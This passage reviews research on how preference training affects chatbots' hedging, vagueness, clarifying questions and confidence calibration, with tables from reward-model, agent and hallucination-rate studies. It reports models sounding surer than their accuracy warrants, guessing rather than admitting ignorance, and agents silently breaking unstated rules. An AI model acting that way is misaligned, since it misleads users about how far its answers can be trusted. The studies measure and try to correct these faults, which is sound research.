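Training on extra pairs partly corrected the bias. The researchers took existing comparisons in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vaguer, and trained the reward models on about 1,000 of these altered pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 36.0). It had started above 50%, so the models still disagreed with people more than a quarter of the time. Their scores on a general benchmark barely changed.

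### Where the two biases come from

In the data that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters chose hedged texts slightly less often than unhedged ones, and the reward model amplified this preference until it almost always favored the unhedged text. A reward model that matched the raters more closely would penalize hedging less, but removing the penalty would require raters who can check the facts or who know that a well-placed hedge is good. Zhou and colleagues suggested training raters and adding more examples of hedging to the data, but warned that simply reversing the labels on existing comparisons could introduce new biases.

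By contrast, the reward model favored vague answers more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the answers in their test themselves, but their own tastes probably don't explain the gap, because they found about the same relationship between vagueness and human choices in a sample of the training data. Across the five styles they studied (vagueness, length, lists, jargon and flattery), the presence of the style correlated at −0.12 with human choices in the test and at +0.36 with the reward model's choices.

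It is less clear how the reward models came to favour vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims are harder to fault, but this fits poorly with the judges' preference for specific answers. Another possibility is that the models favour features that accompany vagueness, such as list formatting. When only one of two answers in the training data was a list, raters chose the list 65.5% of the time, and the vague answer about clarifying questions was a list of headings. A reward model that had learned to favour lists would score that answer highly even if it had learned nothing about vagueness. The rewriting procedure kept the two answers similar in length but did not require the same layout.

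*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes a philosophical case against preference training that goes further than these results. It argues that RLHF produces what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech meant to make an impression, without regard for whether it is true. Frankfurt distinguished this from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. On this view, raters reward fluent and confident answers, so training creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that being right does not increase a chatbot's reward.

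The essay reports no new experiments, and its strongest claim is false of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. On mathematics problems with answers of similar length, the four newer models scored the right answer above a wrong one between 75% and 85% of the time. Being correct does raise an answer's score, but hedging can lower it by more. The essay's argument is also about confidence, but a vague answer can score well without sounding especially confident.

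DeVilling more persuasively distinguishes a model's internal confidence from its wording. A model could have perfectly calibrated internal confidence and still write "The answer is X" every time, giving users no warning of its errors. DeVilling proposes plain statements when confidence is above 90%, qualified ones between 60% and 80%, and prominent doubt below 60%. A reward model that penalizes every hedge discourages the qualified and doubtful answers that any such scheme needs.

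### Does repairing one bias feed another?

Developers usually correct such biases one at a time. Lamparth and Fein, who also studied the hedge penalty, argue with colleagues in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that this can shift the problem elsewhere. They describe cases in which a chatbot that is no longer rewarded for one superficial feature is rewarded for a related one instead.

A simplified version of their mathematics shows how this could happen with length and confidence. Suppose a reward model favours long answers with strength a. Let ρ be the correlation between length and confidence in the chatbot's answers before training, and let β be the strength of the rule that keeps the trained chatbot close to its starting point. Removing the reward for length changes the average confidence of the trained chatbot by

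$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho a}{\beta}$$

Hedges add words, so longer answers may tend to be less confident, which would make ρ negative. If ρ is −0.3, a is 1 and β is 2, average confidence rises by 0.15 standard deviations, even though the reward for confidence has not changed.

The researchers tested this by training a small chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B, with scores from Skywork Llama 8B. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from an answer's score for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) it contained. They repeated each version four times, then asked the trained chatbots trivia questions and had them rate their confidence in their answers.

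| | Before training | No length penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the larger penalty, answers became shorter, as the researchers intended, but the chatbot also became more confident and much less accurate on trivia. Its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, with about four-fifths of the increase coming from lower accuracy and the rest from higher confidence.

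This supports the claim that a repair can have harmful side effects, but the evidence comes from one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts. With the smaller penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were not statistically clear. Flattery, another bias that might have grown, did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues suspect that the length penalty discouraged hedging, which the reward model already disfavored, but they did not count hedges or test this explanation directly.

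The experiment covered a fix for length but not for hedging or vagueness. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models against length, jargon and vagueness together, agreement with people improved on all three, with no sign of a trade-off. But they measured this on existing answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that an evaluator cannot use scores on a fixed set of answers to tell a successful fix from one that shifts the bias, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. A chatbot writes new answers during training, and the same reward model can push two chatbots in different directions. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out a shift.

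Training a chatbot on the scores from the repair for hedges might teach it to hedge everything, because in two of the five reward models the hedged right answer scored slightly higher after the repair than the plain one had. A repair for vagueness might similarly encourage precise but false details. To find out, researchers would have to train chatbots with the repaired reward models and check their new answers.

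### From reward scores to released chatbots

A biased reward model does not always produce an equally biased chatbot. In the experiment with length penalties, Skywork Llama 8B gave hedged answers one of the largest penalties, yet training on its scores alone barely changed the chatbot's stated confidence, from 0.81 to 0.80. This differs from what Leng and colleagues found with other models. The training lasted only 600 steps, and longer training might have had more effect. The chatbot may also have seldom hedged to begin with, in which case the penalty would have had little effect, because RLHF can only reward answers that the chatbot produces.

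The evidence on trained models also concerns confidence ratings more than wording. Leng and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, which most users never do. A chatbot that rates its confidence "9 out of 10" when asked may or may not write "I'm not sure, but" in an ordinary answer. There is no comparable evidence for vagueness, because Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models and automated judges without training a chatbot on their scores.

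These findings may not apply to released chatbots. The studies used publicly downloadable reward models, and the chatbots they trained were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Large companies may use different reward models, and their other training stages and policies on expressing uncertainty could weaken or reverse the effect of a penalty for doubt. The open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged about a quarter of their wrong answers, so training had not eliminated hedging, but that figure alone doesn't show how often they would have hedged without preference training.

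For a direct test, researchers could train copies of one chatbot that differ only in whether the reward model's hedge penalty has been removed. They could then count hedges in right and wrong answers separately, and have people who don't know which copy wrote an answer judge how specific it is.

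## How preference training affects clarifying questions

Clarifying questions are at a disadvantage when people compare single replies. For example, a rater might compare two replies to someone buying a lock, "Order the Model A and fit it yourself" and "Would you rather fit the lock yourself or have someone do it?" Only the first recommends a lock. The question becomes useful in the next turn, when the chatbot can use the buyer's answer, but the rater never sees that turn.

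### What a one-turn reward leaves out

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, express the problem as a difference between two objectives. A chatbot that served users best over a whole conversation would follow the policy

$$\pi^* \approx \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\{\theta,q\}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[U(\theta, q, [a,o]^*, a)\big]$$

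A policy π is a rule for choosing replies. θ is what the user wants, q is the request as written, a is a reply from the chatbot and o is what the user writes back. The term [a,o]* stands for any number of earlier exchanges, U is the usefulness of the conversation to the user, and 𝔼 means an average. RLHF aims at something narrower:

$$\pi^{\text{RLHF}} \approx \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\{\theta,q\}\sim\text{lab}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[U(\theta, q, a)\big]$$

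Raters score each reply by itself, without considering the rest of the conversation. The goals and requests come from the rating exercise, where raters have to guess what a user wanted. Raters may also have different tastes from users. Herlihy and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that raters like long, detailed answers more than users do.

A chatbot can also avoid asking a clarifying question by giving a long answer that covers several cases. For example, it can recommend one lock for people who will fit it themselves, another for people who will hire a locksmith and a third for tenants. Herlihy and colleagues call this hedging, although it is not an explicit hedge and each recommendation can be specific. But covering more cases in the same space leaves less detail for each, so a reward model that scores vague answers higher may also discourage questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM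 Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that in logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat, 45% of the assistants' turns gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, while 2% sought or offered clarification.

Clarifying questions did better than long answers when Herlihy and colleagues let the conversation continue. They had GPT-4 recommend films to simulated users with up to four requirements, and scored each film by the share of requirements it met. Conversations that opened with a question scored zero in the first turn but did much better in the second, especially when the request revealed at most one requirement. Answers that covered several cases scored lower than direct answers, because many of the films were irrelevant to the user. Questions were also the shortest replies. GPT-4 nevertheless tended to answer directly, however unclear the request was.

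This shows that the best first reply depends on whether the score includes later turns. It doesn't show that RLHF gave GPT-4 its habit, because the researchers had no version of GPT-4 without preference training to compare it with. Their simulated users also answered questions willingly and truthfully, which real users may not do.

### What preference training did to early models

Shaikh and colleagues compared models before and after preference training in their 2023 study of grounding. They used conversations between people in three settings: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message instead. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model messages as clarifying questions, follow-up questions, acknowledgements such as "I see",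 or none of these.

The researchers measured how often each act occurred and to what extent the model and the person used it at the same points. They measured the second with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A model that asked a question in every message would have a high question rate but a kappa of 0.

GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of the three acts. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages and clarifying questions in 3.1%. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 10.8% of its messages and never asked a clarifying question.

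To look for a cause, the researchers trained Mistral 7B on example answers and then on preferences, testing ten versions from each stage. Training on examples had no clear effect on agreement with people. Further preference training reduced agreement for all three acts, with a correlation of −0.78 between training steps and agreement on clarifying questions. They also found that in Llama 7B models others had trained on human preferences, the rate of grounding acts fell by an average of 7.0% with the algorithm most associated with RLHF and 12.1% with direct preference optimization.

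These results are weaker for clarifying questions than for grounding in general. Mistral's rate of clarifying questions was 0.47% before preference training and 0.93% after, but both figures are too imprecise to show a change. There is clearer evidence that the timing of its questions became less humanlike.

The preference data may be one explanation. In the dataset the researchers used for Mistral, questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. However, the preferences were synthetic, and the count included all questions, not just clarifying ones.

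Telling a model to ask more questions did not solve the problem. When told to, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its messages, far more often than people did, but its agreement with people on clarifying questions was slightly worse than chance.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, changed what the preference label measures. They replaced the judgment of a single reply with a test of the answer that follows. Their method has six steps:

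1. Take a factual question to which several people have supplied answers. Each distinct answer represents a simulated user who meant the question that way.
2. Have the model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have a second model write each user's reply to each clarifying question. This model knows which answer the user expects.
4. Have a third model answer the original question in the light of each reply.
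5. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. Score the direct answer against the same users.
6. Rank the candidates, placing the direct answer first in any tie, and train the model to prefer the higher-ranked one in each pair.

For k users, the score in step 5 is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{EM}(\hat y_i, y_i)$$

where y is the answer that a user expected, ŷ is the one they received, and EM is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 otherwise.

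Suppose someone asks how long a football match lasts. One simulated user means association football and expects 90 minutes, and another means American football and expects 60. The direct answer "90 minutes" satisfies one of the two and scores 0.5. The question "Do you mean association or American football?" leads to the right answer for both and scores 1, so the model learns to ask it. If both users still receive "90 minutes" after the question "Do you mean a men's or a women's match?", that question scores 0.5 and the tie goes to the direct answer.

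The same thing happens if the model asks the right question but doesn't know how long an American football match lasts. The method therefore rewards a question only when the model can use the reply. A rater judging a single turn would instead be comparing a direct answer that is correct half the time with a question that gives no answer.

The researchers tested this on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a system gives the answers users expected without adding wrong ones.

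| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained on one-turn reward scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The third and fourth rows offer the most informative comparison because those models learned from the same candidate questions and differed only in how the researchers ranked the questions. Ranking by final answers added between 4.4 and 5.6 points. The one-turn reward model was evidently poor at distinguishing useful questions from useless ones. This comparison didn't test whether the reward model also scores direct answers higher than clarifying questions.

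Asking for clarification also raised scores on questions with only one accepted answer, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2. Resolving ambiguity can't easily explain that gain. The simulated users knew the answers and may have given hints, although Zhang, Knox and Choi discarded replies that contained the answer itself.

Deciding when to ask was harder. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask a clarifying question did so about 56% of the time, but its choices matched human labels of ambiguity in only 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It was better at recognizing when its direct answer would be both sufficient and correct, which it did with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for random choices.

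### Rewarding longer conversations

Newer methods extend the reward beyond a single question and reply. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a system that simulates how a conversation might continue after each candidate reply and rewards the reply for its estimated long-term contribution. In a study with 201 people, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time users spent by 10.4%. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards models for when they ask and what they ask, because a reward for the outcome alone might not produce meaningful questions.

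Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent results in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. They removed information from real requests to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knew the full request and revealed a missing detail only when the model asked for it.

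For training, the researchers mapped out possible conversations in advance and gave each useful question the reward

$$R = Q + \alpha \min(n, n_{\max})$$

Here n is the number of missing details that the question recovers, n_max is a cap, and α is a weight. Q is the average value of the conversations that could follow. That value depends on how well the final answer covers the user's requirements, with a penalty subtracted for each further question. A question that recovers nothing gets the average Q of the possible questions at that point, minus the penalty for a wasted turn.

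Suppose a lock buyer hasn't mentioned the deadline or who will fit the lock. A question's reward is Q, the average value of the conversations that follow, plus α for each missing detail it recovers. If α is 0.1, asking about both details, with a Q of 0.8, gets a reward of 1.0. Asking only about the deadline, with a Q of 0.6, gets 0.7. Asking about colour when the buyer has no preference, with a Q of 0.7 and a penalty of, say, 0.05, gets 0.65. Training makes the combined question more likely because it has the highest reward.

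The effect on Qwen3.5-27B was large, and it differed from the effect of an instruction to ask:

| Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the goal is unclear | Asks when the goal and details are missing | Asks when the request is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With an instruction to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After training | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

If half of all requests lacked both a clear goal and details, there would be a 95% chance that something was missing when the trained model asked a question. When the model with the instruction asked one, the chance would be only 52%, barely above the 50% for any request.

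The trained model did less well on unfamiliar material. On a separate set of ambiguous factual questions, it asked for clarification in only 16.3% of cases, up from 1.1%. Other new methods have also had mixed results. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), assistants were trained to ask questions before generating images, but they still stopped asking too early when they could choose how many questions to ask.

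### How often current systems ask

Models still rarely ask clarifying questions in ordinary chat, but some agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools, now ask more often. Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested seven models as released, and none asked about more than 11% of the unclear requests. Larger models had no consistent advantage.

Agents vary much more in how often they ask clarifying questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user and office tasks with missing information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on computer tasks with missing information, using four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context).

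| System | Test | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Chat: unclear goal / goal and details missing | 1.6% / 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same | 8.8% / 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same | 2.4% / 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Office tasks with a tool for asking | 52% of sessions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same | 23% of sessions |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The same | 0% of sessions |
| Five models in Codex, NanoBot or OpenClaw | Incomplete computer tasks | 8.5–10.7% of runs |
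| The same five in NullClaw | The same | 26.6% of runs |

The chat and agent figures are not directly comparable, because an agent has many chances to ask during a session. None of these tests covers the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. How often a model asks also depends on more than its training, since the same five models asked about two and a half times as often in one of the four harnesses as in the others.

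A low rate of clarifying questions is not always a fault. In the comparison by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, human assistants handling bookings and similar tasks also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. The evidence against the chat models is stronger because the researchers had removed information from the requests.

Agents that do ask often ask too late. On one set of tasks, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing goal at different points. When they supplied it a tenth of the way through, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 78%, compared with 40% when they never supplied it. Supplying it 70% of the way through no longer helped. When the models controlled the timing, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the halfway point.

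Agents also seldom ask about rules they haven't been given. When Huang and colleagues left out a restriction, such as a ban on using certain data, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about the same as with full instructions, but every completed run broke the missing rule. A user who saw only the finished work could easily think the agent had understood the whole task.

Some companies now directly train their models to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says the company trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. In actual use, its programming agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent to some extent asks when clarification is needed, but Anthropic cautions that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Only 13%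 of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches.

### What these rewards measure

Training that rewards whole conversations can reward clarifying questions for leading to better answers, but it doesn't measure whether users keep checking those answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and users catch half the errors by checking, so they accept 15 wrong answers. After training, the chatbot asks clarifying questions first and gives only 20 wrong answers. If the questions also persuade users to stop checking, users accept all 20, so overreliance rises along with the reward for correct answers.

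Coverage of the user's requirements is an even less complete measure, because a recommendation that mentions the buyer's one-week deadline could score well while giving a false delivery date. A question that makes users feel understood may raise satisfaction without improving the answer. Users in the *CollabLLM* study may have saved time because they needed fewer corrections or because they checked less.

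Simulated users that only supply missing details can't show whether teaching a chatbot to ask clarifying questions changes how many of its mistakes people accept. A direct test would be to plant mistakes in the chatbot's final answers and count how many real users accept before and after it learns to ask. Zheng and colleagues planted mistakes in two of the three responses each participant saw.

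## Whether current models' hedges match their errors

Preference training discourages hedges, but released models still use some, and these help users only if they appear on answers that are likely to be wrong. A model has no direct way to identify its own errors, so the most it can do is hedge when its internal confidence is low. Researchers therefore study how closely a model's wording matches its internal confidence, and how closely both match its actual accuracy.

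### How researchers measure the match

The usual way to estimate a model's internal confidence is to ask it the same question many times. If it keeps giving the same answer, researchers treat it as confident. If its answers contradict one another, they treat it as unsure. With the smart lock, the procedure might go like this:

1. The chatbot answers, "The Model A will probably arrive in time."
2. Researchers put the question to it 20 more times.
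3. A second model judges which of the new answers contradict the first one. Suppose 12 do. The chatbot's internal confidence in its first answer is then 1 − 12/20, or 0.4.
4. People, or a model that imitates their judgments, rate how sure the first answer sounds. Suppose they rate it 0.7.
5. The gap is 0.3, so the match between wording and confidence is 0.7.

In symbols, for a statement s and K repeated answers,

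$$\text{conf}(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of answers that contradict } s}{K}, \qquad \text{match}(s) = 1 - |\,d(s) - \text{conf}(s)\,|$$

where d is how sure the wording sounds. If the chatbot had said flatly that the lock would arrive in time, d would be about 1 and the match only 0.4.

A simple average over many answers can hide a chatbot's failure to hedge. Suppose a chatbot words 100 answers with complete certainty, but its internal confidence is 1 for 80 of them and 0.5 for the other 20. The average match between wording and confidence is 0.9, although the chatbot hedged none of the 20 uncertain answers. Giving each level of confidence equal weight lowers the score to 0.75. If the levels were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a chatbot that always sounded certain would score 0.5.

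A chatbot can score high without hedging its errors. If it has learned a false delivery date, it may repeat that date all 20 times. Its internal confidence is then 1, so stating the date without a hedge matches that confidence perfectly, even though the lock will reach the buyer a week later.

### Whether wording tracks internal confidence

The match is loose even in large commercial models. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) scored three of them on ten sets of questions, using a refined version of the measure above, on which 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 averaged 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. The models were given a prompt to help them express uncertainty faithfully, so their ordinary answers would probably score lower.

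A model could score low even if it hedges consistently. It might, for example, say "perhaps" whenever it is 90% confident, which would mislead most readers, though regular users or software could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences containing it, then checked whether that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

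The code worked fairly well on similar questions but less well on different ones. GPT-5's average error was 0.11 when the new questions came from the same set and 0.26 when they came from another of the 11 sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, 0.08 and 0.12, because its internal confidence was nearly the same whichever phrase it used. This made the phrases easy to predict, but it also meant they carried little information. The other models' phrases were also bunched together, although their internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1.

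Most models' phrases ranked in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but much of this agreement came from plain wording, which Liu and Cohan had counted as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was unaffected. So a user can learn something from whether these models hedge, but usually very little from whether they write "perhaps" or "probably". Sadi and colleagues likewise found that the models they tested were wrong more often when they hedged, though those models also made many errors in plain wording.

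### What "very likely" means to people and to models

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared models' phrases with the accuracy of their answers instead of with their internal confidence. They compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases from earlier psychological research, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then gave models a list of phrases to use, collected their answers, and calculated the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether answers containing it were right. The table shows some of the values for GPT-4o on science questions.

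| Phrase | People's reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

People take "very likely" as a much stronger endorsement than "I think", but GPT-4o was more often right when it used "I think". A user who checked the "I think" answers and accepted the "very likely" ones would have been checking the more reliable answers.

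The individual values are rough. "Can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" were all exactly 0.355, which suggests the method had too little data to tell them apart. The value of zero for "likely" can hardly be typical of GPT-4o in general. The values also describe how often the answers were right, not what GPT-4o would say if asked what "very likely" means.

The researchers' tests of discrimination are more reliable, because they pool all the phrases. They measure the chance that a right answer carries a more confident phrase than a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. People's ordinary readings of the phrases scored above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where they scored 0.41, which means its wrong answers tended to sound surer than its right ones. Fitting the phrases' values to GPT-4o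 raised the score to about 0.6, but that is still weak, and ordinary users don't have the fitted values. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may use the phrases differently.

Some of the mismatch between models' hedges and their errors comes from how they choose words, separately from how they estimate confidence. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, a set of 100 probability estimates for an event such as a flood, so the models didn't have to judge their own knowledge. The models picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the forecast was, which depended on how tightly the estimates clustered. A model lost points if it called one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely", or if it left some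 of the phrases unused.

The models mostly chose the same phrase when they saw the same estimates again, but the order of their phrases often did not match the order of the numbers. Giving the models the central probability and the strength of the evidence directly made them less sensitive to whether the subject was cancer or restaurants, but they remained miscalibrated. The researchers concluded that the difficulty was in putting the numbers into words.

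The models did much worse on certainty than on likelihood, but the certainty test was harsh. For an event with a probability of about 45%, the standard deviation of the estimates was roughly 7 percentage points in the least certain forecasts and under 2 in the most certain. A sensible person might lose points by calling all of these forecasts "highly certain".

### Differences between languages

English speakers probably get the best-calibrated answers. Terranova and colleagues, whose survey of native speakers showed how differently people read the same hedge, also tested 23 versions of open-weight models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They estimated confidence in four ways: from the probability the model gave its chosen option, from repeated answers, from a stated percentage, and from hedges, which they converted to probabilities using the survey responses.

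Averaged over these methods, calibration was significantly better in English than in German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese or Hindi, but the difference from French was not significant. Models also answered more questions correctly in English, but language was still associated with calibration after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The averages include measures that users never see, so they don't show how much worse the hedges themselves are in each language.

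Readers also differ by language, and Japanese speakers read less confidence into the most confident phrases than speakers of the other languages did. Translating English hedges word for word into Japanese would therefore convey a different level of confidence, even if the model's knowledge were the same.

Across languages, the models' internal probabilities were the best guide to how often they were right on multiple-choice questions. Hedges were worse, and stated percentages were worst. The researchers also removed the answer options and tested a few models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on open questions, which are closer to ordinary chat. Hedges then did slightly better than internal probabilities, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 49 points compared with 54, but gaps that large mean neither would be much use to someone deciding which answers to check.

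### How often leading models guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can also say so instead of answering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether models do this, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models. The firm replaced many of the questions in October 2026.

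The firm calls its measure of guessing the "hallucination rate", and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly right answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

The formula leaves out right answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, 18 wrong and 2 partly right, and declines to answer 10. Its rate is 18 out of the 30 it didn't get fully right, or 60%, although only 18% of all its replies were wrong.

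In autumn 2026, leading models differed widely in how often they gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, when they lacked the right one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so 4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did so 59% and 55% of the time at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

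A model can know a lot and still have a high hallucination rate. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it got right. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and had a net score of 67, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These figures imply that about 12% of its replies were wrong and that its hallucination rate was about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest rate on the test, 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

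For overtrust, the error rate among the questions a model answers may matter more. Leaving aside partly right answers, Claude Fable 5.2 was wrong in about 12 of 91 answers, or 13%, on questions the firm chose to be difficult. A user who assumed that any answer it gave was correct would be wrong about that often on these questions.

The formula also has no category for hedged answers. If the year was 1988, "I'm not sure, but it was 1987" presumably counts as simply wrong. So the test measures whether models admit ignorance outright, and a model with a high rate might still have warned users about many of its guesses.

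Developers can change this behaviour quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose only modestly. Both figures come from the older set of questions, so the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not evidence that OpenAI's models started guessing more again.

Guessing can also result from how developers score models. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that rewarding right answers without penalizing wrong ones encourages models, and the companies training them, to attempt every question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nothing, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses a point, as in the firm's net score, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The net score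 still rewards a model for answering when it is 60% sure, and a user would want that answer hedged.

### Training a model to hedge accurately

Liu and colleagues developed a method called reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback, which rewards a model for matching its stated confidence to its internal confidence and for knowing how well it has done so. ("Metacognition" is the psychological term for monitoring one's own thinking.) It works as follows:

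1. The model learns from examples to put a confidence score after each sentence of its answer.
2. It rates how well its hedges match its internal confidence on a large set of factual questions. The researchers keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest for training.
3. For each question, the model writes several answers. The researchers estimate its internal confidence in each sentence from how far the answers agree.
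4. Each answer earns a reward mainly for confidence scores that match these estimates. Smaller parts of the reward depend on whether the answer is right, whether the confidence fits the facts, and whether the format is correct.
5. The model predicts what share of the confidence scores in its answer are close to its internal confidence, and the researchers compare the prediction with the true share.
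6. Among answers whose scores match better than average, training gives extra weight to those with an accurate prediction.
7. After training, a second model replaces the confidence scores with hedges that suit the text and the reader.

The sixth step is the new one. The accuracy of the prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{true}})^2$$

and the method multiplies the above-average part of the reward for matching by 1 + Z. Suppose an answer has five sentences and four have good confidence scores, so the true share is 0.8. If the model predicts 0.7, Z is 0.99. If it predicts 0.2, Z is 0.64. When the reward for matching is 0.10 above average, the first answer gets credit for 0.199 and the second for 0.164. Both count as good answers, but the model learns more from the one it judged correctly.

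The table gives the average match over ten sets of questions, on the scale on which GPT-5 scored 0.61.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Trained without the sixth step | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Trained with the full method | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| After a second model added hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The extra weighting helped Llama somewhat and Qwen much more. Without it, Qwen did well on questions like those in its training but poorly on most others. Training used only one set of factual questions, yet the improvement carried over to mathematics and other subjects. Accuracy also rose, from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen.

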